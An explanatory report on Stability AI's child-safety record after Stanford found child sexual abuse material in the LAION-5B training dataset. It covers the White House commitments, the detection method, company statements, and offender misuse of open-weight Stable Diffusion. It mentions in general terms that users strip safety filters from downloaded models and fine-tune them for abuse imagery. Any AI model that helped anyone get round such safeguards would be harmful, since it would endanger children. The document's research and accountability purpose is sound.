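# Stability AI's child-safety and societal-risk record after the LAION-5B findings

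## What Stability AI promised, and the models it makes

Stability AI is a British artificial intelligence company best known for Stable Diffusion, a family of models that turn written descriptions into images. Emad Mostaque founded the company in 2019. Stable Diffusion became well known in August 2022, when anyone with a good home computer could download and run it for free. Prem Akkaraju, the former head of the visual effects company Weta Digital, now runs Stability AI. In August 2026, the company described itself as a maker of AI products for professionals in music, gaming and entertainment.

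On 12 September 2023 the White House announced that Stability AI had made voluntary commitments on AI safety, along with Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI. Seven other developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had made such commitments in July. Three months after Stability AI signed, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported child sexual abuse material (CSAM, images or videos that show the sexual abuse of a child) in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. Whether the company kept its commitments on child safety depends on what they required and which models they covered.

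### The seventh commitment

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains eight commitments and mentions children only in the seventh, whose heading calls for research on the societal risks of AI, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, and protecting privacy". Under that heading, companies "commit generally" to strengthening their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), furthering privacy and research on AI safety, "protecting children", and managing the risks of AI "proactively". The document does not specify which harms to children the pledge covers. The White House left children out of its own summary on the day of the announcement, though it added that the companies would roll out AI that mitigates societal dangers.

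The seventh commitment has no metric, deadline or auditor. The fourth and sixth are easier to check, because an outsider can look for the bounties, contests or prizes that companies promise to people who report weaknesses, and for the public report they promise on each significant new model within scope. Under the seventh, a company could hire one safety officer and say it had kept its promise, while a critic could cite a single abusive image as proof that it hadn't. No one can enforce the commitment either. When the first seven companies signed, Michael Depp, a researcher at the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), observed that the administration's work on AI risk had so far produced mostly nonbinding statements and voluntary frameworks, and that going further would take Congress.

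The signatories intended the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force, but nobody is assigned to decide when that has happened. Under their terms, a change of president does not end the commitments. Because the seventh commitment covers bias, privacy, safety research and children, a law on any one of these would replace only part of it.

### Does the promise cover existing models?

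The document has a scope clause that, on a quick reading, seems to exempt Stability AI. The clause limits the commitments that "mention particular models" to generative models "overall more powerful" than the best one the company had when it signed. Stability AI's best image model at the time was SDXL 1.0, which came out on 26 July 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI launches text-to-image model Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 on Amazon Bedrock* (2023). Stability AI's *Announcing SDXL 1.0* called it the company's flagship. If the clause governed the seventh commitment, that commitment would not cover SDXL 1.0 or the image models before it.

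The wording of the seventh commitment suggests that the limit does not apply to it. It mentions no particular model and concerns staff, research, privacy, children and the risks of "AI systems" at large. The drafters wrote "in scope" or "within scope" into five other commitments, on red-teaming (deliberately testing a model for harmful outputs), the security of model weights, the reporting of vulnerabilities, the labelling of AI-made content, and public reports, but left it out of the seventh. The omission fits the subject matter, since a trust and safety team normally works for a whole company and not only on its newest product.

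Stability AI would have a better argument in the preamble, where the signatories recognise that responsibilities differ with a company's role in developing a system, and that managing risk is "specific to the capabilities of each AI system". On that basis it could claim to owe less for a model that somebody else published. The argument has some merit, but it supports a smaller obligation much better than it supports none. A narrower reading would confine the whole commitment to research, as the heading does, and treat the sentence on children as a statement of general attitude. The phrase "commit generally" slightly supports this reading, but under it the words "protecting children" would have no effect.

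Taken at its word, then, the promise is company-wide and vague. Its own terms yield four questions that evidence can answer:

- Did Stability AI have safety staff, and did they have the authority to change or stop a release?
- Did it carry out or pay for research on the risks of its systems, including risks to children?
- Did it protect children in practice, in its training data, its models and its services?
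- Did it manage risks before harm occurred, as "proactively" implies, or afterwards?

### How the models work, and where a developer can step in

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image that fits the user's text remains. A large set of numbers, called weights, steers this process, and the developer sets them by training the network on captioned pictures. The photo agency Getty sued Stability AI over copyright and trade marks, and in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) the High Court of Justice judge found that Stable Diffusion does not store its training data. However, expert witnesses for both sides agreed that such networks can memorise an image that appears many times in their training data.

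The pictures came through LAION-5B, a dataset that the German nonprofit LAION announced in March 2022. It consists of 5.85 billion web addresses, each with a caption, and contains no images. Developers must download the pictures from those addresses to train on them, so at some point they hold a copy of each one and have a chance to check it. Stability AI admitted in the Getty case that it had donated hosting services to LAION around the time the dataset was published.

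Developers can run two kinds of check on training images, and also on what users upload and generate if the model runs on a server they control. The first, hash matching, compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known CSAM, so it cannot find uncatalogued material, including newly generated images. The second, an NSFW ("not safe for work") classifier, scores how likely an image is to be sexually explicit, and the developer chooses the score above which images are rejected. A strict cut-off also rejects many innocent images. The classifier cannot identify CSAM because it does not assess whether the person shown is a child.

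That proviso separates the two ways Stability AI distributes its models. A hosted service runs on servers the developer owns or rents, so the developer can filter requests and results, block users and change the rules quickly. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights. The developer can include a filter but can neither stop users from removing it nor recall copies already downloaded. In its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* of 22 August 2022, Stability AI told users that the software included a safety classifier by default and that they could readily adjust its settings. The accompanying licence made users responsible for ethical and legal use.

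The High Court of Justice quoted at length a chat from 8 August 2022 between Stability AI staff and Apolinário Passos, an engineer at Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. Passos imagined someone who "takes the open model without safety safeguards, generates horrible things" and posts them as Stable Diffusion. He suggested different names for the open model and the filtered service, but they kept the same name. By October, Mostaque claimed 1.5 million users for DreamStudio, the company's hosted service, and Stability AI counted more than 200,000 downloads of the open version.

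### The versions of Stable Diffusion

The version numbers do not follow the calendar: 1.6 is younger than 2.1.

| Version | Date | Who trained it | Who released it | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.4 | August 2022 | CompVis and Runway researchers, on Stability AI's computing cluster | CompVis for download; Stability AI as a hosted service | Subsets of LAION-5B |
| 1.5 | October 2022 | Runway, with computing power from Stability AI | Runway, for download | LAION-5B data |
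| 2.0 | 24 November 2022 | Stability AI | Stability AI, download and hosted | Subset of LAION-5B, filtered for adult content |
| 2.1 | 7 December 2022 | Stability AI | Stability AI, download and hosted | As 2.0, with a looser filter |
| SDXL beta, 0.9 and 1.0 | April, June and July 2023 | Stability AI | Stability AI; the beta hosted only | Subsets of LAION-5B |
| *White House pledge* | *12 September 2023* | | | |
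| SDXL Turbo | November 2023 | Stability AI | Stability AI, for download | Subsets of LAION-5B |
| 1.6 | November 2023 | Stability AI | Stability AI, hosted only | Subsets of LAION-5B |
| 3 Medium | June 2024 | Stability AI | Stability AI, for download | Unclear |
| 3.5 Large, Large Turbo and Medium | October 2024 | Stability AI | Stability AI, for download | General description; no dataset named |

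Responsibility for the early versions of Stable Diffusion is contested. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* of 10 August 2022, Stability AI credited the work to Patrick Esser of Runway, a separate AI company, and Robin Rombach of CompVis, an academic research group in Munich. Stability AI added that the training had run on its own cluster of 4,000 processors. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, version 1.1 was trained first on an English-language subset of LAION data and then on 170 million high-resolution images from LAION-5B. CompVis built each later version, up to 1.4, by continuing to train the one before, so they all built on the data used for version 1.1.

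Getty argued that Stability AI was responsible for the downloads of these versions. The High Court of Justice disagreed because CompVis had published the files on its own pages, while Stability AI had collaborated, paid for computing and publicised the launch. The ruling is good evidence of who released version 1.4, but weaker evidence of who bears responsibility in the everyday sense, because Getty had expressly not argued joint liability and the judge held that mere assistance could not make the company directly liable for these particular wrongs. Stability AI accepted that it had offered version 1.4 to the public through DreamStudio. CompVis had advised against using the weights in services or products "without additional safety mechanisms and considerations". Getty has since appealed, though Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* describes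 an appeal about copyright only.

Stability AI first claimed Stable Diffusion 1.5 as its own and later distanced itself from the model. Runway put the weights on Hugging Face in October 2022. In the thread *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee julien-c wrote that Stability AI had asked for a takedown and had called the release a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach, named Esser and Rombach as the developers, and thanked Stability AI for "the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request. A later press report in the AI Incident Database also describes Runway as the model's creator and says Stability AI paid for the computing power. A company spokesperson stressed to the reporter that Stability AI had not released version 1.5, which is correct but does not address the company's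 role in the training or its brief claim of ownership.

From version 2.0 onwards, the models were clearly Stability AI's own. Rombach had joined the company by then, and it trained version 2.0 from scratch and published it under its own name. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* also states that the company's DeepFloyd team assembled the LAION-5B subset. Stability AI disclosed less about later releases. The model cards (the fact sheets that accompany a release) for versions 1 and 2 had warned of adult material in LAION-5B. The High Court of Justice noted that the cards for SDXL had neither this warning nor any account of the training data, although Getty and Stability AI agreed that SDXL had also been trained on LAION-5B subsets. For version 3.5, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* describes the training data only as "a wide variety of data".

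Stability AI has not released a numbered successor to Stable Diffusion 3.5. In August 2026, AWS's *Stability AI in Amazon Bedrock* still presented 3.5 Large as the company's most advanced text-to-image model. The Decoder's *Stability AI launches Brand Studio for brand-consistent image generation* describes a shift from open models towards commercial products.

### What came before the pledge

Stability AI made its promise on 12 September 2023, after it had released every version up to SDXL 1.0, including the one from August 2022. Training or releasing those models therefore did not breach the promise. It may still have been careless, but that should be judged by a different standard, such as what a developer could reasonably have known about web-scraped images in 2022.

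The pledge covers what the company did after signing, including with old models. DreamStudio went on offering version 2.0 until early 2024. SDXL Turbo and version 1.6, both built on LAION-5B data, came out two months after the signature and a month before the Stanford report. The dispute over the scope clause matters for these two models because neither is clearly "more powerful" than the flagship of September 2023. SDXL Turbo is a faster model distilled from SDXL 1.0, and version 1.6 makes smaller images. If the clause applied, the pledge might not cover either of them. Even 3 Medium would be arguable, since the company conceded that the model had fallen short of expectations, according to Campus Technology's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion 3.5 Text-to-Image Generation Model* (2024). Only the 3.5 series, which Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* calls "our most powerful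 models yet", would clearly be covered.

Stability AI could do little about copies downloaded before the pledge. It could stop distributing its own copies, filter its hosted services, pay for research into detection and report what it found, but it could not alter or delete copies on other people's computers.

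## What Stanford found in LAION-5B, and how Stability AI answered

David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, began searching LAION-5B for CSAM in September 2023, the month Stability AI signed the White House commitments. Earlier that year, the observatory and Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, had examined CSAM made or altered with generative models in *Generative ML and CSAM*. The new search began with a tip from the AI researcher Alex Champandard, who had come across an entry whose caption appeared to describe child exploitation, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). On 20 December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that he had found many hundreds of known abuse images in the dataset, along with new suspected images that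 outside experts then confirmed.

Thiel told Justin Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023) that the sample that prompted the search produced no matches. People in the field had shared anecdotes about suspicious captions, but nobody had measured the problem, partly because American law forbids almost everyone, including researchers, from searching for child sexual abuse images.

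### Searching without looking

Thiel's team started with the links that LAION's own NSFW classifier had rated most likely to be explicit, and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each image and does the hash matching. The team did not view or store the images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that may lawfully view such material, then checked the matches, discarded false ones and marked those where it could not judge the person's age.

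Thiel then used LAION's numerical descriptions of the images to find others similar in theme to the confirmed matches, and sent those to PhotoDNA too. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in one segment of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 new candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA found 88 more matches among these, but they represented only 43 different images because some appeared as many as eight times.

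Both steps depend on catalogues of known material. To look for uncatalogued images, the team ran some of the remaining candidates through a Thorn classifier built to recognise CSAM, and passed the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian Centre. It also compared fingerprints in LAION's records with a list from NCMEC, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. This comparison misses an image if any detail of it has changed, but it works even when the link is dead.

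PhotoDNA accepted five queries a second by default. Checking all of LAION-5B at that rate would have taken about 37 years, so the team had to sample. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team examined more than 32 million entries, or about half of one per cent.

### What the totals count

The press figure of "over 3,200" refers to the 3,226 entries that one or more of these methods flagged as suspected instances. "Over 1,000" refers to the 1,008 that outside experts confirmed. The other 2,218 remained suspect. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the Canadian Centre confirmed matches "where possible"; it presumably could not inspect images that had gone offline. David (2023), in *Researchers uncover child abuse imagery in popular AI training dataset*,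 gave a third figure of at least 1,679 illegal images. It matches neither of Thiel's totals and its basis is unclear, so it is safer to leave it out of comparisons.

Thiel called his count a significant undercount because catalogues of known CSAM are incomplete, the NSFW classifier misses some material, and he had no access to the images as LAION had originally collected them. About 30 per cent of the links he checked were dead. A link that was dead in late 2023 may well have worked in 2022, when CompVis and Stability AI trained their first models, so the images he could not retrieve may also have gone into Stable Diffusion. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number was probably at least 30 per cent higher, and that his "gut feeling" was two to five times what he had found.

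### Two ways a model can learn to produce such images

Before the study, researchers had assumed that image models produce CSAM by combining concepts learned separately from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children, which doesn't require abuse images in the training data. Thiel's finding raised the possibility that models also learn directly from photographs of real abuse.

CompVis very likely trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on some of these photographs. According to its figures, it first trained version 1.1 for 237,000 steps on the English part of LAION's data, at 2,048 images a step, and it lists no safety filter for that stage. That is about 485 million images, or a fifth of the English entries if none was repeated. LAION (2024) later checked fingerprints that Thiel had supplied and found 788 matching entries in the English part.

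Thiel was careful about how much these images changed what the models can do. He wrote that the amount of CSAM did not necessarily have a drastic effect on a model's output, beyond its existing ability to combine concepts, but that it "likely does still exert influence". He had measured only the dataset. Isolating the effect would require comparing a model trained with the abuse images to one trained without them, and Thiel told Hendrix that researchers still needed to study how the material had affected version 1.5. O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, went further than the evidence when they wrote that the images had made it easier for AI systems to produce realistic abuse imagery.

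The proportions suggest that the model's ability to generate CSAM comes mostly from combining sexually explicit material with ordinary images of children. The suspected CSAM was one entry in 1.8 million. When LAION later removed most of the sexually explicit material from a copy of the dataset, it took out 176 million entries, more than 50,000 times as many. The abuse images probably matter most where they are repeated, because the network may memorise them. Thiel warned that repeated images could reinforce the likeness of particular victims, and CompVis had taken no extra steps to remove duplicates before it trained version 1. Training on the images also harms victims regardless of what the model generates. Dan Sexton, chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove CSAM from the internet, told 404 Media that victims would not welcome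 knowing that a machine had learned from their abuse.

Hash matching would remove known abuse images from the training data but leave the model just as able to combine the concepts of sexual content and children. To prevent that as well, a developer has to exclude either sexual images or images of children, and versions 1.1 to 1.5 contained both. Stability AI's chief executive understood the problem a year before Thiel's report. In November 2022, when users complained that version 2.0 could no longer produce nudes, Mostaque replied, according to The Decoder, that no critic could explain why anyone should publish a model containing both explicit content and images of children.

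### What Thiel recommended

Thiel asked everyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or work with an intermediary to clean it. He also wanted distributors to withdraw models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures, where feasible. Withdrawing all of them would have been difficult, since there were thousands by his count and many people had copies on their own computers.

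He advised developers to check images against lists of known CSAM before training. IT World Canada reported that he also thought datasets scraped from the whole web should be used only in research, and that public models should be trained on smaller, better-sourced ones. He questioned whether developers should use photographs of children at all without the families' consent.

Thiel at first hoped to remove only the links to abuse images. He changed his mind because LAION's files have a public change history, so anyone could have compared the old and new versions to get a list of those links.

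### Stability AI's answer

Stability AI replied to reporters on the day of publication. In its fullest statement, to 404 Media, it first said that Runway had released version 1.5. It then said that Thiel's report concerned LAION-5B as a whole, while "Stability AI models" were trained on a filtered subset, and that it had trained those models further to reduce any remaining bad behaviour. The company also said that it prohibited unlawful use, hosted only versions with filters, blocked unsafe requests and results on its own platform, and had invested in labelling AI-made images.

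Stability AI also told O'Brien and Hadero of the Associated Press that it had taken "proactive steps" since taking over the exclusive development of Stable Diffusion. Ben Brooks, its head of public policy, told Forbes in *Stable Diffusion 1.5 Was Trained On Illegal Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023) that the company knew of no confirmed CSAM on its platform and was committed to reporting to NCMEC as appropriate. When The Register asked whether Stability AI had known about the CSAM in LAION-5B, a spokesperson declined to say, but added that the company had disagreed with Runway's decision to release version 1.5.

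Stability AI's point about Runway is accurate, but the company left out the computing power it had supplied. Its claim that it disagreed is consistent with the takedown request of October 2022, although that request concerned intellectual property. More importantly, Stability AI did not address version 1.4, which was trained on images from the same unfiltered collection and offered by the company through DreamStudio.

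The word "filtered" also needs careful reading. CompVis says the later training data for version 1 was filtered for image size, visual appeal and the absence of watermarks. Stability AI said at the launch that the core data had been filtered by how "beautiful" the images were. A spokesperson could therefore truthfully call the data for version 1.4 a filtered subset, although the filtering did nothing to protect children.

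The claim is much stronger for version 2.0. LAION's classifier scores images from 0 to 1, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* reports a cut-off of 0.1. That is strict enough that it would have excluded most of the known CSAM in LAION-5B, because most of it scored near the top of the scale. Two weeks later Stability AI released version 2.1, which it had trained further with a cut-off of 0.98, according to a copy of the model card on Hugging Face. That cut-off would also have excluded most of the known CSAM, but LAION recorded 92 of Thiel's finds with scores low enough to pass. Outsiders cannot check the claim for SDXL, because its model cards do not describe the training data.

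Researchers later showed that the version 2 models could still generate sexually explicit content despite these filters, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025). In its statements to 404 Media, Forbes, The Register and the Associated Press, Stability AI did not mention hash matching of its training images or any plan to search the copies it held.

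On its current safety page, *Stable Safety*, Stability AI claims "robust filters on training data" for versions of Stable Diffusion "developed exclusively by Stability AI". The word "exclusively" leaves out versions 1.1 to 1.5, which the company helped to create, and so makes the claim easier to defend than its broader statement of December 2023. A reader who knows Stable Diffusion as Stability AI's product would not guess that the excluded versions include the one Thiel considered most harmful.

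Stability AI also spoke of LAION-5B as though it were somebody else's dataset. LAION compiled it, but the datasheet for *LAION-5B* lists Hugging Face and Stability AI as sponsors. The dataset's creators also wrote there that it contained sexually explicit and abusive material, that their safety tags were imperfect, and that "under no circumstance" should anyone put models into production using the dataset as it stood. They strongly advised against using it in end products. Stability AI had thus helped pay for a dataset whose creators warned against building products such as DreamStudio on it without further curation.

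Google had trained its image model Imagen partly on LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. In 2022 it decided not to release the model after an audit of LAION-400M found pornography and racist slurs. The audit did not report CSAM, but Google's decision weakens the defence that no developer at the time expected to find CSAM in a public research dataset. Lloyd Richardson, director of information technology at the Canadian Centre, told Forbes that databases already held some of the abuse images in LAION-5B, so the people who compiled the data could have filtered them out. A company that downloaded the pictures for training could have run the same check.

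### LAION withdraws the dataset and cleans it

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Thiel published his study. It had learned of the study from Bloomberg and later complained that Stanford should have warned it privately first, as researchers usually do when they find a security flaw. The complaint has some merit, since Thiel confirmed that he had not contacted LAION beforehand.

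LAION had received other warnings, though. In 2021 its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote in a public chat that the team had tried to remove illegal images but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 someone reported an entry that seemed to concern paedophilia. A LAION engineer replied seven months later that the link was dead and that he had removed it. Developers had been flagging at least some of the images in online forums since April 2023, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, said that year that he knew of no CSAM in the dataset but had not reviewed it in great depth.

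LAION had tried to filter the data with keywords and an image-recognition model, but Thiel thought some of the keywords were poorly chosen. He told Hendrix that, with a child-safety organisation's help, LAION could have removed every catalogued image while assembling the dataset.

The clean-up supports him. LAION planned to return the datasets in January 2024 but did not do so until 30 August. With the IWF, the Canadian Centre and Stanford as partners, it compared more than 16 million fingerprints of suspected CSAM with those of its own entries, and removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008. LAION had computed its own fingerprints in early 2023 to guard against tampering, so by then it lacked only the lists of suspected CSAM fingerprints. Comparing the old and new versions could have singled out the abuse images, a problem that had discouraged Thiel, so LAION removed tens of millions of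 other entries at the same time.

LAION calls 2,236 links a strict upper limit and says this refutes estimates of many thousands. The limit holds only for images that its partners had catalogued by July 2024 and that its exact fingerprints could match. LAION also argues that most of the 2,236 links were probably dead, which is reassuring for someone who downloads the dataset today but is weak evidence of what developers downloaded in 2022.

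Stability AI was not among the partners that LAION named, although it had sponsored the original dataset.

### Version 1.5 disappears from its official page

The withdrawal of the dataset did not affect the models trained on it. At the end of December 2023, Thiel knew of no platform that had removed any of them, and he considered the models a greater source of harm than the dataset. In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), Thorn called Stable Diffusion 1.5 a "uniquely high risk" because its training data contained CSAM and because it had learned from explicit images of adults alongside ordinary photographs of children.

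The official download of version 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for eight months after Thiel's report. Runway removed it on 29 August 2024, the day before LAION published its cleaned dataset. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, and gave no child-safety reason. An article in the AI Incident Database had already asked Hugging Face and another platform why they still offered version 1.5 and the models derived from it.

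Stability AI could not delete a file from Runway's page, but it could have asked for the file's removal, as it had in 2022 to protect its intellectual property. Its public response to Thiel's report did not ask for this or call on others to stop distributing the model.

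## How released Stable Diffusion models were misused

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its official page in August 2024, but this only stopped new downloads from that page. People who already had the model kept it, and according to Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), no other host appeared to have removed it. By then, researchers had known for more than a year that offenders were using version 1.5 to make CSAM.

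### Why safeguards do not follow a downloaded model

Users of a hosted service can try to get round its filters with unusual wording, but they cannot switch them off. A downloaded copy of Stable Diffusion runs entirely on the user's own computer. Its safety filter is a separate program that checks finished images, and the model works equally well without it. Users can disable such filters with minor changes to the code, according to Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff's *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). Because the model needs no connection to Stability AI, the company sees neither the requests nor the images and cannot detect or report crimes committed with it.

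Users can also alter the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of pictures until it produces more of what they want. One form of fine-tuning takes less computing power because it leaves the original weights alone and stores the changes in a small extra file, which is easy to share. In December 2025, analysts found 202 customised models on a single dark-web forum, including some trained on images of known victims, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026).

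A developer who wants a safeguard to last therefore has to build it into the weights. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how unsafe training images affect image generators, makes this argument for filtering the training data. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) accept that enough fine-tuning can still teach a filtered model to produce explicit images. But they expect the extra work to deter many people, because many of those who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. They also describe a recent method of suppressing explicit content that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning.

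Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation have seen members of dark-web forums warn each other off cloud-based models because the operator might trace them, and some forums ban anyone who tries to use one. Hosting a model gives a company the means to prevent abuse, but the company may not use them. In January 2026, users of Grok, a hosted generator from Elon Musk's company xAI, were making up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour, according to a count cited by Kamachee and colleagues.

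### What investigators found

The Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn published a joint study of AI-generated CSAM on 24 June 2023. They found that people dedicated to the sexual abuse of children were using Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make this material, and they expected images indistinguishable from photographs to become common very soon. The observatory's summary, *New report finds generative machine learning exacerbates online sexual exploitation*, warned that the problem would probably get worse unless many different parties intervened. This use of Stable Diffusion was already public knowledge when Stability AI signed the White House commitments eleven weeks later and promised to protect children.

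The study also found that photorealistic AI-generated images made up less than one per cent of the CSAM files shared in a sample of online communities dedicated to child sexual abuse. About 66 per cent of the AI-generated images looked photorealistic. When Thorn repeated the analysis, the share of files was still around one per cent, but 82.8 per cent of the AI-generated images looked photorealistic. A steady share is a poor guide to absolute numbers, because these communities also circulate large amounts of older material.

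In 2024 Thorn reported that dark-web communities still most often made AI-generated CSAM with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had been trained further on explicit images of adults. Such derivatives generally came from hobbyists and informal groups rather than companies. Thorn therefore thought that better data curation by the original developers would have had a limited effect unless the hobbyists had taken the same care. This point favours Stability AI, even though Thorn wants version 1.5 withdrawn.

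The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) began monitoring AI-generated abuse images in early 2023 and published its first report on them that October. The IWF found that offenders were using open-source tools, in particular Stable Diffusion and software based on it, according to *The dark reality of Stable Diffusion* (2024), a blog post by CameraForensics, which sells image-analysis software to investigators. According to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), the number of AI-related reports the IWF could act on rose by 380 per cent in 2024.

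In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. It counted 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos that year, up from 13 the year before. These totals cover all kinds of AI systems, and the IWF does not attribute them to any one company, so Stable Diffusion's share cannot be calculated from them. However, the IWF says open-source systems "remain the tool of choice" for offenders because they run locally and without moderation.

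The true numbers are certainly higher, because offenders keep models and images on offline devices and exchange them over encrypted networks, where the IWF cannot look. AI-generated material is still a small part of the CSAM its analysts handle.

### The prosecution of Steven Anderegg

In October 2023, Meta reported an Instagram user to NCMEC who seemed to have sent AI-generated abuse images to a child. NCMEC passed the report to the police, who traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. In May 2024 a grand jury indicted him for producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors and for sending obscene material to a minor. Prosecutors alleged that he had used Stable Diffusion to make thousands of realistic images of young children and had described the process to a 15-year-old boy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Arrested for Producing,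 Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*. The Independent, citing a court filing, reported that his devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of them CSAM.

The government alleges that Steven Anderegg ran Stable Diffusion on his own laptop and had added components that extended what it could depict. Lee (2026) set out these allegations for the federal appeals court in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* but did not specify which version Anderegg used. Ella Irwin, a senior executive at Stability AI, said after the arrest that the images came from an earlier version of the tool.

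Stability AI played no part in detecting the images and could not have done so. Meta noticed them because Anderegg allegedly sent them through its service, and neither company would have known about them if he had kept them on his laptop.

Trial judge James Peterson has since dismissed one of the four charges, possession, because the Supreme Court held in 1969 that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. The appeals court upheld his decision on 25 August 2026. After its 1969 ruling, the Supreme Court allowed governments to ban home possession of CSAM that shows actual children, but prosecutors conceded that Anderegg's images show none. Lee wrote that the judges had "some concerns" about where these precedents draw the line but had no power to change it. Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) reported that one judge wrote a concurring opinion calling for new guidance from the Supreme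 Court.

The other three charges stand, and Anderegg is presumed innocent. The ruling makes it harder to prosecute someone for privately possessing wholly synthetic abuse images, so it matters more whether a model can produce them. It does not protect people who make or distribute such images, or who possess abuse images of real children.

### The version 2 filter and its aftermath

Developers already knew in 2022 that filtering the training data could reduce this ability. When OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 that April, it reported that it had removed explicit images from the training data, had tested the model with outside red teams, and was filtering both requests and results. Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people. They found no public report by Stability AI of red-teaming the first version of Stable Diffusion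 for sexual content. They overstate Stability AI's role by treating it as the publisher of all the version 1 models, but the company did offer version 1.4 on its own service and could have tested it.

Stability AI released version 2.0 in November 2022. It said it had filtered explicit images from the training data to restrict the model's ability to generate CSAM, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), an NPR report that draws on coverage in The Verge. Users protested, and one called the change "censorship". In forum posts that Kamachee and colleagues collected, people complained that the model was bad at generating nudity, celebrities and artists' styles. One wrote that users had abandoned it because it could not generate explicit content.

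Stability AI loosened the filter two weeks later for version 2.1, and it did not disclose how it treated explicit images when training SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues infer from the amount of explicit material people made with SDXL that Stability AI had resumed training on such images. They may be right, but much of SDXL's ability to produce explicit images could also have come from hobbyists' fine-tuning. The inference conflicts with Stability AI's current claim that it used robust filters on the training data of every version it developed alone. It also fits poorly with a Fortune (2023) report, published five months after SDXL came out, that new versions of Stable Diffusion had made misuse much harder.

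### Comparing the versions

Kamachee and colleagues checked whether the filter had made a difference by counting explicit material on a large website for sharing image models and the pictures made with them. They ran three searches for explicit images from each generation of Stable Diffusion and also counted the fine-tuned models tagged as explicit.

| Generation | Explicit images found | Models tagged explicit | Explicit models per non-explicit model |
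|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | At least 179,345 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Version 2 | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The website shows no more than 100,000 results for a search, so the two large image totals are minimums.

Version 2 had far fewer explicit fine-tuned models than version 1 or SDXL, mostly because few people used it for anything. The ratios imply that the website held roughly 113,000 fine-tuned models of version 1, 47,000 of SDXL and 1,100 of version 2. About a third of the version 1 models were explicit, compared with 41 per cent for SDXL and 17 per cent for version 2. Version 2 therefore had about a hundredth as many models as version 1, and the explicit share was about half as large.

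If people avoided version 2 because it could not produce nudity, the filter caused most of the fall. But they had other complaints, and Kamachee and colleagues accept that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes may have contributed. *No Safe Dose* offers clearer evidence of cause because its experiments isolated the effect of the training data. Raising the proportion of unsafe images from zero to 1.2 per cent increased the rate of unsafe outputs from about 16 to about 20 per cent, while tripling the size of the model made almost no difference. Nudity and sexual content were among the categories most affected by the change in training data.

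The website counts cover explicit images in general, most of which presumably show adults, rather than CSAM specifically. They come from a single English-language website and miss everything people make in private. They also combine versions 2.0 and 2.1, so they cannot show whether the looser filter mattered.

A more awkward objection to filtering is that a filtered model may protect nobody if an unfiltered one is always available. Users who disliked version 2 could stay with version 1.5 or wait for SDXL, and Thorn's findings suggest that offenders did stay with version 1.5. Kamachee and colleagues reply that small obstacles still change what most people do. They cite research in which removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, although anyone determined could still find the copies. The comparison is reasonable for teenagers who want to humiliate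 a classmate, but less convincing for the dark-web communities that Thorn studied, whose members already have the older models and know how to modify them.

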